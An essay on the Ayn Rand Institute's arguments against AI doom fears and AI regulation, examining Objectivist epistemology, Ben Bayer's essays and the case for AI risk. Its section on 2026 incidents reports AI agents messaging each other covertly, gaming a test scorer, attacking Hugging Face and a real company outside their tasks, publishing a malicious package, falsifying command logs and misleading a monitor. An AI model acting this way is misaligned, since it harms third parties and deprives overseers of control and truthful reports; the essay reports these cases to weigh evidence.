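# The Ayn Rand Institute on AI Doom, Pauses and Regulation

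## The Ayn Rand Institute and the philosophy behind its view of AI

The Ayn Rand Institute (ARI) is a Californian non-profit that promotes Objectivism, the philosophy of the Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982). Since 2023 its staff have discussed artificial intelligence in essays and podcasts. They hold that fears of an AI catastrophe are unfounded, and that governments should not pause AI development or regulate the companies that build it. Both positions rest on Rand's views of knowledge, morality and government.

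Leonard Peikoff, a philosopher and Rand's heir, founded ARI in 1985, three years after her death. Most of its work is education. Metro Silicon Valley's *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley* compares it to the Gideons because it has given thousands of copies of *Atlas Shrugged* to schools and other institutions. ARI marked its fortieth anniversary in 2025 with what its chief executive called "big swings", according to New Ideal's *Tal Tsfany Unveils ARI’s Ambitions for Mainstreaming Objectivism*. The plans it announced that summer include 500,000 free books a year, accreditation as a university by 2028, and a website that uses AI to give each visitor a personal course of study.

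*New Ideal* is ARI's journal, with essays on current events from an Objectivist standpoint. ARI also runs a discussion programme, New Ideal Live, which was renamed The Ayn Rand Institute Podcast around the end of 2024. Four speakers do most of the talking about AI on the programme. Mike Mazza, who has written in favour of deregulating spaceflight and lectured on the philosophy of science, appears most often. Ben Bayer, an ARI fellow, writes chiefly on ethics and religion. Robertas Bakula usually covers economic subjects such as antitrust and taxation, and Tristan de Liège usually covers moral ones such as friendship and sacrifice. All four discuss AI as part of a general commentary on politics and culture. ARI publishes a list of topics with each episode, but the entries are terse (one reads, in full, "Invalid regulatory concerns"), so they show more about what the speakers discussed than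 about how they argued.

The philosopher David Kelley founded the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organisation separate from ARI, in 1990 after a break with Peikoff. Kelley holds that later thinkers may extend and correct Objectivism, while ARI holds that the name covers only Rand's own philosophy. The Bulwark's *Elon Musk Thinks He's an Ayn Rand Hero* reports that the investor Peter Thiel has addressed the Atlas Society's annual gala.

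### Four premises from Rand

Few academic philosophers have taken Rand seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) says this is partly because she wrote polemically, seldom considered objections, and often dismissed other philosophers after a cursory reading. Even many readers who like her conclusions find that her arguments do not support them. Still, her arguments form a system, and ARI's remarks on AI are hard to understand without it.

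Rand began her ethics by asking why anyone needs values. She defined a value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep", and she argued that only something that faces an alternative can act this way. The basic alternative for a living thing is life or death; a plant, for example, dies if it stops drawing water. Life is therefore the standard of value in her view, so whatever furthers an organism's life is good for it and whatever threatens its life is bad. Human beings stay alive by thinking and by producing what they need. Rand concluded that reason is the human means of survival, that rationality is the fundamental virtue, and that productive achievement is the noblest activity.

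This gives technology a moral standing that it lacks in most ethical theories. In Rand's last novel, *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), the heroes run a transcontinental railway and build a motor that draws limitless energy from static electricity, and Rand meant readers to see these as moral feats. ARI extends this admiration to weapons. When it announced a lecture on the atom bomb at its 2024 conference, it applied to the Manhattan Project Rand's description of Apollo 11 as "an achievement of reason, of logic, of mathematics".

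Objectivism's standard of value is life, so a technology that destroys life is bad by the same standard that makes the railway good. An Objectivist who believed a machine would kill everyone would have a selfish reason to want it stopped. ARI therefore disagrees with people who fear AI first of all about facts and evidence. The moral argument becomes decisive only once it is settled whether the danger is real.

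ARI's doubts about the danger of AI draw on Rand's theory of knowledge. She held that animals perceive things, while human beings also form concepts. A child who has seen several tables forms the concept "table" by retaining what they share, a flat surface on supports, and leaving out their particular sizes and materials. The concept then applies to all tables, including future ones. Concepts build on other concepts, up to abstractions like "justice" or "electron", but the first ones must come from perception. Rand also held that this kind of thinking is voluntary. A person has to choose to focus their mind rather than let it drift, and free will consists in that choice.

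A follower of Rand might use this to answer warnings about a machine smarter than any human. Robbins (2026) wrote such a reply in Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche published outside ARI. Its argument is that the machine cannot form concepts because it perceives nothing, so anyone who calls it smarter than people must answer the question "Smarter at what?"

In a related argument about goals, Rand asked her readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage, change or destroy. She concluded that such a robot could have no values, because nothing could ever be good or bad for it, and took this to show that only living things have values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the example shows only that an invulnerable thing has no values. Real robots break, and a broken robot performs its function badly or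 not at all, so some things can be said to be good or bad for it. The reply seems right, and it matters for AI because it removes one simple argument that a machine cannot pursue anything because it is not alive. In the autumn of 2025, ARI's commentators Bayer, Mazza and de Liège discussed the background in two long episodes on recent books about free will and the origin of purpose in living things.

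Rand's best-known moral position is her defense of selfishness and attack on altruism, but her use of both words misleads newcomers. By altruism she meant the doctrine that one has a duty to sacrifice oneself to others, and by sacrifice she meant giving up something one values more for something one values less. In her sense, helping a friend who matters to you is not a sacrifice. She rejected the idea that other people's need creates a claim on your life, and held that each person's proper moral purpose is their own life.

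The philosopher Robert Nozick questioned Rand's step from life in general to one's own life. He asked why choosing to live should commit a person to their own long-term survival rather than to the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand's only available answer is that any other ultimate end would lead to death if followed consistently. That seems too strong, since many people have cared most about something beyond themselves and lived to old age. If there is no better answer, a person who worries about the survival of humanity for its own sake has made no obvious mistake, and ARI needs another reason to call the worry irrational.

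ARI's writers bring altruism into the AI debate because they see it at work whenever a government asks people to give something up in an emergency. In a talk on 4 July 2025, Bayer argued that Republican leaders imposed Covid lockdowns because they could not stand up to moral pressure to sacrifice. He makes a similar charge against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

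The last premise comes from Rand's politics and is the most direct argument against regulation. Rand held that rights are freedoms to act, and that they can be violated only by initiating physical force, which she thought included fraud as an indirect form. In her view, the government's sole job is to protect rights, so it may use force only in retaliation, through the police, the courts and the army. A law against assault meets this standard, but a law requiring a company to get a licence before it releases a product does not, because it threatens fines and prison for people who have harmed nobody. The objection applies however wise the regulator is, and it covers state direction of business as well as state restraint. ARI's commentators accordingly attacked *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book by two executives of the software company Palantir that calls for government-directed technology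 projects, as a Trojan horse for central planning.

The ban on initiating force is difficult to apply to danger. ARI accepts that government has some role in infectious disease, as its philosopher Onkar Ghate explains in *A Pro-Freedom Approach to Infectious Disease*, even though someone who carries a virus into a crowded room may intend no harm. If the state may act against such a threat, the ban alone can't determine what it may do about a machine that might kill people. That also depends on how likely and how serious the harm is. Objectivists prefer courts to regulators because a firm that causes ordinary damage can pay compensation afterwards, but this doesn't work if the harm leaves nobody alive to claim it.

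### The argument for AI doom

AI doom is the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The bluntest version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at almost every kind of thinking, with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Because the claim is about what would happen if a superintelligence were built, the limits of current AI systems do not refute it.

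Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument by dividing intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. A driver predicts where the traffic will be and then chooses turns that lead to the airport. In this sense, a system is more intelligent if it predicts more accurately and brings about particular outcomes more reliably, across more kinds of situation. Their definition doesn't refer to consciousness, free will or concepts. A follower of Rand can object that wide-ranging prediction and steering require conceptual thought, but that objection is then a testable forecast about what machines without conceptual thought will be unable to do.

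Engineers train these systems rather than writing goals into them. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs score well. It rewards behaviour, and many different inner aims can produce the same good behaviour during training. Those aims lead to different behaviour later, when the system meets new circumstances or gains options it never had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like sweet tastes and invent sweeteners with no calories. Making a system's aims match its makers' intentions is called the alignment problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares think no one knows how to solve it.

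The last part is about conflict. A system with almost any goal can pursue it better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Humans use resources and might try to switch the system off. This could go badly even if the system hates no one, because people would be in its way. If it really predicts and steers much better than they do, they lose, for the same reason that an amateur loses to a strong chess program without being able to say beforehand which move will beat them.

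Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas with no stake in the dispute, declined to say whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right when so many qualified experts disagree. Its reviewers agreed with them that money, optimism and competition are driving developers forward recklessly, but complained that the book often relies on parables and science fiction. That complaint is fair about the story of how a superintelligence would take over, but it has less force against the point about training, which concerns how engineers already work.

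People can want the state to act without being certain of disaster. The writer Scott Alexander puts the odds that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 percent, and the psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", yet Robbins notes that both think AI is dangerous and favour regulating it without banning it. ARI rejects even that middle position, so it has to answer the moderate worry as well as the extreme one. To do so, Objectivists can draw on their distinctive theory that an arbitrary claim, one offered without evidence, deserves no probability at all.

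### What ARI has published on AI

ARI's commentary on AI in 2026 has come mainly through its podcast. New Ideal's *Sitemap* (2026) lists more than twenty articles from January to early April, including one against fears of overpopulation and climate change, but none about AI. The readings ARI recommends with the five 2026 episodes below are all by Rand, her former associate Nathaniel Branden or ARI's own writers and speakers, and none are by Yudkowsky or other AI risk researchers. The date of the 2023 episode comes from New Ideal's *Marketing AI Without Empowering Resentment* (2026), and the other episodes' dates come from the Ayn Rand Institute podcast feed up to 18 June 2026.

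- **12 May 2023:** *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*.
- **5 June 2025:** *A Central Planner's Trojan Horse*, on *The Technological Republic*, with Elan Journo, Mazza, Nikos Sotirakopoulos and Bakula.
- **12 February 2026:** *Fear of Progress*, on opposition to self-driving cars, with Bakula and Mazza.
- **12 March 2026:** *Anthropic vs. Trump*, on the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its technology, with Bayer and Mazza.
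- **23 April 2026:** *Marketing AI Without Empowering Resentment*, on AI companies' publicity campaigns, with Bayer, Mazza and de Liège.
- **11 June 2026:** *The Pope's Screed Against Human Intelligence*, on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical about AI, with Bayer and Connor O'Leary.
- **18 June 2026:** *From Sanders to the Trump White House*, on Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI wealth fund and a White House order blocking access to Anthropic's newest models, with Bakula and Mazza.

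## The 2023 podcast: AI doom as a claim without evidence

On 8 May 2023 Ben Bayer and Mike Mazza recorded a discussion of AI with Chad Mills, a software engineer, and the Ayn Rand Institute (ARI) released it four days later. ARI was still recommending the discussion in April 2026, as one of the resources for its episode on AI companies' publicity.

The page for the Ayn Rand Institute's *Threats to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the recording and a list of nine topics, but no transcript. Some of the topics are uncontroversial, such as the most impressive uses of AI and how to guard against malicious people and states. Three of them amount to a case against people who fear AI: that fears of an AI doomsday are arbitrary, belong to science fiction and are "philosophically invalid"; that a singularity, the point at which AI improves itself too fast for humans to follow, is unlikely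 because AI differs in kind from human conceptual understanding; and that the push to pause AI development is irrational and will hold back human progress. The list doesn't include the arguments for these conclusions, but Objectivists, including Bayer, have written at length about the theory of knowledge behind them.

The push for a pause included the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They did not want to halt AI research in general, and they worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. By 5 May, three days before the ARI recording, 27,565 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the prominent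 AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

They also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". That puts the burden of proof on the builder, whereas Rand put it on whoever alleges a danger. In *Atlas Shrugged*, a government body called the State Science Institute warns that a new alloy may possibly crack after heavy use, while admitting that it has no evidence for a ban. Bayer discussed the scene on the philosophy blog Check Your Premises well before the podcast. He objected that nobody can confirm or refute the warning, because the institute raises a possibility without offering evidence for it.

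### From arbitrary to certain

Leonard Peikoff set out the theory behind Bayer's point in lectures that Rand endorsed in 1976, and again in a 1991 book. He grades conclusions by the evidence for them. He calls a conclusion possible when it has "some, but not much, evidence" and conflicts with nothing already known. It becomes probable as the evidence grows. According to the Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Certainty*, it is certain when the evidence is conclusive in a given context of knowledge and no evidence supports an alternative.

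Peikoff defines an arbitrary claim, in the Ayn Rand Lexicon's entry *Arbitrary*, as one with no evidence of any sort: "its basis is neither direct observation nor any kind of theoretical argument". "Possible", "probable" and "certain" all describe amounts of evidence, so none of them applies to such a claim. One also cannot call it false or give it a probability of zero, because that would require assessing it and finding that it contradicts the evidence. Peikoff compares an arbitrary claim to the sounds a parrot makes. He thinks people should carry on as though nobody had spoken, and that even trying to refute it is a mistake. In a lecture on the Ayn Rand Institute's course site, he applies this to extra-sensory perception and astrology, and criticises agnostics who say that nobody can prove such things either way.

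Peikoff's rule matters a great deal for arguments about catastrophe. If someone gives AI doom a one-in-a-million chance, multiplying that by eight billion lives gives 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify considerable expense to prevent. Under Peikoff's rule, there is no probability to multiply, so the calculation can't begin. This is an advantage because anyone can invent a disaster with higher stakes than the last one, and a person who felt obliged to give every such story some small probability would end up obeying whoever told the most extravagant one.

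Most philosophers who work on what makes a claim possible use a weaker standard, which requires only that nothing we know rules the claim out. Bayer argues that a claim is possible only if there is positive evidence for it. He counts the philosophers J.L. Austin, Norman Malcolm and Jonathan Adler as partial allies, and he acknowledges that several journals had rejected his paper on the subject. But people who warn of AI doom give reasons for their view, so it can be judged by ARI's stricter standard.

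### Whether the doom argument is arbitrary

By Peikoff's definition, a claim that rests on a theoretical argument is not arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Soares make such an argument, starting from how engineers train AI systems. Similar arguments were in print before the podcast. The pause letter's notes cite Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and Richard Ngo's paper of the same year on the alignment problem in deep learning. These arguments may be bad, but they still need an answer, and "arbitrary" was the wrong word for them even in May 2023.

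The Objectivist philosopher Gregory Salmieri comes close to conceding this in a note on the doctrine for the Ayn Rand Society. In the discussion below the note, he says that a philosophical theory is not arbitrary for someone who believes it because of the arguments for it. He adds that the concept exists to help people avoid a bad way of thinking themselves, not to let them infallibly spot and condemn it in others. On that view, a researcher who has worked through the argument that robots will kill us does not hold the idea arbitrarily, though someone who has merely picked it up may well do so.

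ARI could make a better objection, that the doom argument isn't grounded in observation. Robert Tracinski, an Objectivist writer outside ARI, accuses the Rationalists, a community in which fear of AI spread, of relying on "a floating chain of deductions" in *The AI Doomsday Cult* (2024). He means that each step follows from the one before but no observation supports the whole. Detailed scenarios are especially open to this charge. In *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander co-wrote, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills the survivors with drones. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage under the heading "Really? Really?" Nobody has evidence for these details, but a person can think that AI might escape human control without believing any particular story about how.

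Salmieri suggests that an idea for an invention is a rational hypothesis, rather than a fantasy, if it rests on knowledge of what real things can do. Flying horses fail this test, and he puts the warp drives of *Star Trek* near the borderline. For AI doom, the relevant knowledge would be observations of AI systems that act against their makers' wishes without being told to, get around barriers, and are capable enough to do serious damage. Peikoff also holds that knowledge is contextual, meaning that a conclusion is valid relative to the evidence available at the time. A verdict from 2023 therefore has to be checked against what has happened since.

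### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a string of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of them had impossible tasks, because their flaw did not allow a break-in. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examines what they did next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

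About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they kept going because they wrongly assumed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others to try to fool the scorer. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

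This is evidence for part of the doom argument, because it is a small example of trained systems pursuing something their developers didn't intend. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could exploit software. Some of them instead worked together, without being asked, to get a passing score by routes that OpenAI had tried to close.

However, the agents were trying to get a test score and showed no sign of wanting to harm people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did falsify the record of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, but only in small and easily noticed trials. METR also had to use AI tools for much of the reading, and it called these tools often unreliable.

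In the Claude incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, four Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The agents did not cooperate with one another. They had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

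Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. To check whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

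Anthropic called this recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to escape oversight. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. An optimist can fairly take that as a sign that ordinary engineering is reducing the problem. Less reassuringly, one of the monitors Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was misled by the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

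ARI's speakers could reply that small harms are not evidence of a catastrophe. Hacking by reckless software is a nuisance with known remedies, and they could count it among the real problems that they contrast with doomsday. They would be right about the scale of the harm. But the doom argument rests on the claim that capable systems will pursue whatever their training instilled, even where this conflicts with what their makers wanted, and not on the amount of damage at Hugging Face. People have now watched a system behave this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds support. METR studied the most capable internal models at four companies and concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

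AI doom therefore seems to have "some, but not much, evidence" behind it. On Peikoff's scale, that makes it possible, provided that nothing known contradicts it, but far from certain.

### A difference in kind

ARI's claim about conceptual understanding could supply the contradiction. If machines cannot think in concepts, and no machine can escape human control without doing so, then AI doom is false. That would be a much stronger conclusion than calling it arbitrary. It would also differ from ARI's description of the singularity as "unlikely", a judgment that requires weighing evidence. ARI can consistently call the singularity unlikely and AI doom arbitrary only if the singularity deserves an assessment and the doomsday scenarios do not.

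Rand's account of concepts suggests how the argument might go. She wrote in 1966 that a parrot learns to "speak" by memorising sounds, while a child learning a word grasps what it refers to in reality. A language model learns from text and has never seen a table, so it looks more like the parrot. Critics of AI with no interest in Rand have used the same image for large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is the first work in the pause letter's notes. But for the comparison to count against the singularity, ARI also needs the premise that a system without concepts cannot do the work of improving AI.

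In Robbins's pastiche, Rand asks anyone who calls a machine smarter than people, "Smarter at what?" One answer is mathematics, which is a demanding test for the Objectivist view because few subjects depend so heavily on abstraction. By late 2026, AI systems had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

A follower of Rand can say that these systems recombine concepts that humans formed and wrote down, and that only the people who read the proofs understand them. That may be true, but anyone who defends the theory of concepts this way has to give up the prediction. If a machine can find a proof without understanding it, it may also be able to find better designs for AI without understanding them.

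A singularity would depend on AI's ability to do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far about that ability. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. More computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

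The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusion.

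Even if the figure were exactly two, we could not tell from it whether a singularity is coming. Suppose a new generation of AI takes a year to build, the next takes six months, the next three, and so on. The total time never reaches two years, however many generations there are. This is the singularity in its simplest form. If AI's help instead cuts every generation to six months and no further, progress is permanently twice as fast but does not keep accelerating. A single comparison between two periods is consistent with either pattern. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took this as grounds for alarm. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong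 or that bottlenecks may appear.

ARI's forecast could still come true, but its reason for the forecast is weaker, because METR credited most of the speed-up to systems that, on ARI's account, do not understand anything.

### Consciousness, values and goals

Tracinski also argues that fear of superintelligent AI, and excitement about it, often rest on a mistaken theory of consciousness. The theory, which he calls representationalism, treats consciousness as a stream of images or data on an internal screen. If it were right, a chatbot trained on text from the internet could plausibly become conscious and acquire an intelligence of its own. Tracinski thinks that consciousness requires direct and independent contact with the world, and that a chatbot has no such contact.

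He may well be right about consciousness, but his argument assumes that dangerous intelligence depends on it. A system can predict and steer the world well without experiencing anything, and that ability is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in contact with the world in the ordinary sense that they sent commands to real computers and adjusted to the results. Most of Tracinski's essay is about the abuse that former members reported at Leverage Research, a group with ties to effective altruism. Those reports are disturbing, but they don't bear on whether AI is dangerous.

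Rand's description of an indestructible robot in "The Objectivist Ethics" (1961) counts against using it to argue that a machine without values would have no reason to do anything to us. She denied that the robot could value anything, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as calling it an entity "which moves and acts", so she took for granted that it could act. Rand made no prediction about machines, and ARI does not mention the robot in its topic list for the episode.

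A system can pursue a goal without valuing anything. A chess program wins by selecting moves that lead to checkmate, though it would be odd to say that checkmate is good for it in Rand's sense, as water is good for a plant. A system also does not need to value its own existence to resist being switched off.

Rand's view fits one detail of the July incident. Some agents ended their own runs, and risked failing their tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An organism that valued its life as Rand described would not give it up to improve a stranger's test score. This is some evidence against stories in which a machine becomes conscious and fights to stay alive, but the same agents helped attack a real company for a score.

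## Ben Bayer's essays: fear of AI as religion and as altruism

Ben Bayer has also set out his arguments at length in two essays that bear on AI. He mostly asks where the fear of AI comes from, and spends little time on whether AI is dangerous. In one essay he traces the fear to a religious suspicion of human knowledge, and in the other to a religious duty of self-sacrifice.

### Playing God

In April 2023 the Wall Street Journal ran *Artificial Intelligence in the Garden of Eden*, a column by Peggy Noonan, a former speechwriter for Ronald Reagan. Noonan saw Apple's logo, an apple with a bite out of it, as an unconscious warning. Eve ate the fruit because the serpent told her she would become like God, and Noonan believed that the people building AI "want, possibly unconsciously, to be God". She predicted that something bad would happen and wanted AI curbed or stopped.

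Bayer replied in an undated New Ideal essay, *If Creating AI Is ‘Playing God,’ Make the Most of It*. He points out that people have brought the same charge against many technologies. In the nineteenth century, religious critics opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they read Genesis as saying that God had ordained that women should suffer. More recent critics objected to in vitro fertilisation and genetic engineering. In all these cases, scientists were using knowledge to control nature and improve human life. Bayer thinks that if this is playing God, we should do it more often.

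Bayer accepts that people can cause disasters by meddling with things they don't understand. His example is Walter Freeman, an American doctor who promoted the transorbital lobotomy, a brain operation through the eye socket, as a treatment for mental disorders. Freeman lacked the surgical expertise and continued despite poor results and criticism from more experienced colleagues. Hundreds of people died unnecessarily. Bayer attributes the deaths to "criminally foolhardy ignorance", not to playing God.

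He also accuses Noonan of altering Genesis by having the serpent promise Eve that she will know everything, which would be a foolish thing to want. In the Bible the serpent promises knowledge of good and evil, which Bayer thinks any conscientious person should want. (Some biblical scholars read "good and evil" as an idiom for everything, which would make Noonan's paraphrase fair.) Noonan quotes Augustine's definition of pride as a craving for "undue exaltation", and Bayer replies that Augustine calls Adam's exaltation undue only because Adam disobeyed. That isn't quite right, because Augustine goes on to explain that exaltation is undue when the soul abandons God and becomes a kind of end to itself. But the correction helps Bayer, because Rand taught that every person is an end in themselves, which is the idea Augustine was condemning.

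So Bayer's argument about theology is stronger than Noonan's. The charge of playing God has been a poor guide to which technologies are dangerous, and Noonan has no evidence about what engineers unconsciously want. At the start of the essay, Bayer sets out to refute only this one bad reason for pessimism. He admits "real uncertainty" about the impact of any new technology and says he worries most about malicious users, especially hackers.

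Bayer ends with a much stronger claim, that "Noonan and kindred AI doomsayers" want to regulate AI in the name of a superstition, and he calls their position absurd. But Noonan also gave reasons unrelated to Genesis. She cited the investor Ian Hogarth, who had just warned in the Financial Times that a future AI could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. She said that nobody had controls on AI development or even a plan for them, and that Silicon Valley no longer deserved trust because it had profited from political polarisation and encouraged internet addiction. Bayer defends Bill Gates against her jokes about his reading habits but doesn't mention Hogarth. She also quoted Yudkowsky, whose argument is based on how engineers train AI systems, so refuting Augustine doesn't answer it.

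The lobotomy example works against Bayer's conclusion. If the danger lies in using forces one doesn't understand, it matters how well AI developers understand their systems. They set up a training process and then test what it produces, and they are sometimes surprised, as OpenAI was in July 2026. Freeman could at least have learned from his first bad results. Someone who fears AI doom can accept everything Bayer says about Freeman and add that AI developers resemble him more than they resemble the pioneers of anaesthesia. Whether that comparison is fair depends on the engineering, which Bayer doesn't discuss.

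RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (27 April 2023) also replies to Noonan's column, but on economic grounds. It argues that success in Silicon Valley doesn't last, so its leaders are hardly gods. Its example is Apple, which went public in 1980 in the biggest initial public offering since the Ford Motor Company's and was close to bankruptcy less than 17 years later. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a few companies will rule forever, but it doesn't address worries about the AI systems themselves.

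### From a drowning child to 80 trillion people

Bayer's other essay, *Effective Altruism's Faith-Based Sacrifice for the Future*, came out in New Ideal on 22 March 2023, the same day as the pause letter. It is about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to help others most. The movement had become notorious a few months earlier, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's main funders, and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had advised him years before to make billions and give them away.

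Bankman-Fried favoured longtermist causes, and longtermists worry that AI might someday turn on humanity and try to exterminate it. Bayer thinks they reach this priority by following ordinary moral assumptions to their end. He reconstructs their reasoning from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and from the philosophers behind it:

1. Morality is largely about treating other people's interests as we treat our own.
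2. Distance makes no difference. Peter Singer argues that we should care as much about a stranger on the other side of the world as about a child drowning in front of us.
3. Time makes no difference either. Derek Parfit, MacAskill's mentor, argued that someone's distance from us in time matters no more than distance in space.
4. Most people may be yet to come. MacAskill mentions 80 trillion future people, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom a number with 58 zeros.
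5. A tiny chance of losing all those lives, multiplied by their number, is therefore a huge expected loss, and preventing it takes priority over most present needs.

More radically, Parfit also doubted that a person has a stable identity through life. On this view, working for your own future is a sacrifice for somebody else. If he is right, you have no special reason to favour yourself, and only the total amount of happiness matters.

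Bayer finds the longtermists' conclusions absurd. They include having more children to raise total happiness even if the average falls, and settling outer space for the same reason. He blames altruism for these conclusions, since longtermists are "just following the logic" of it.

But the conclusion depends on several premises, and a critic can reject any of them. You could care equally about everyone who will ever live and still see no loss when possible people never come into existence. In that case, the 80 trillion would count for little in weighing the danger of extinction. You could also refuse to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, as many philosophers with no objection to altruism do. Bayer needs to show that impartial concern is the faulty premise, and he can't do that just by pointing out that the conclusion is absurd.

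### The sums without future people

Bayer says that longtermists can suppose "the odds of a robot apocalypse to be tiny" and still get a large expected value. With MacAskill's figure, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth

80,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 80,000,000 expected lives.

A reader may well be suspicious of a number like that, since nobody can measure a change of one in a million in the risk of extinction. Now leave future people out and suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing the 8 billion who are alive. The expected loss is

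8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000 lives.

The two answers are the same. If the risk is around 1%, people have as much reason to worry about their contemporaries as the longtermist calculation gives them to worry about the distant future. Only someone who thinks the risk is very small needs to count the 80 trillion to justify worrying.

Many of those who worry about AI doom don't think the chance of it is very small. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports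 Hubinger's estimate but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others, which is close to Bayer's worry about malicious users.

These figures are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. An Objectivist can argue that the figures are arbitrary and should not enter a calculation, because the people who offer them have no evidence. The 2023 podcast makes that argument, which has nothing to do with altruism. Bayer's attack on altruism therefore doesn't help to dismiss AI doom, whether or not that argument succeeds.

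A Randian egoist wouldn't judge a risk by adding up strangers' lives. But a 1% chance that she, her children and her friends will all die is serious by her own standard. She may still do little about it, because her own efforts would hardly change the outcome or because she thinks AI's benefits are worth some danger. So she has reason to care whether AI is safe, but she isn't committed to supporting a pause.

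Longtermism affects how much delay seems worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths and that a pause delayed it by one year. To save as many lives as it lost, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points if we count only people now alive, but by less than one in a million if we count 80 trillion future people. Bayer is right that a longtermist could ask living people to give up a great deal for a tiny reduction in risk. This is a good objection to very long pauses justified by longtermism, but a much weaker one to the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter.

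### A premise inherited from Christianity

Bayer also argues that the premise of impartial concern rests on faith. Singer distrusts our moral intuitions about particular cases. He thinks a drowning child nearby moves us more than a starving child abroad because of evolution, so the feeling is a poor guide. Yet he accepts as self-evident the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that each of us must regard anyone else's good as much as our own.

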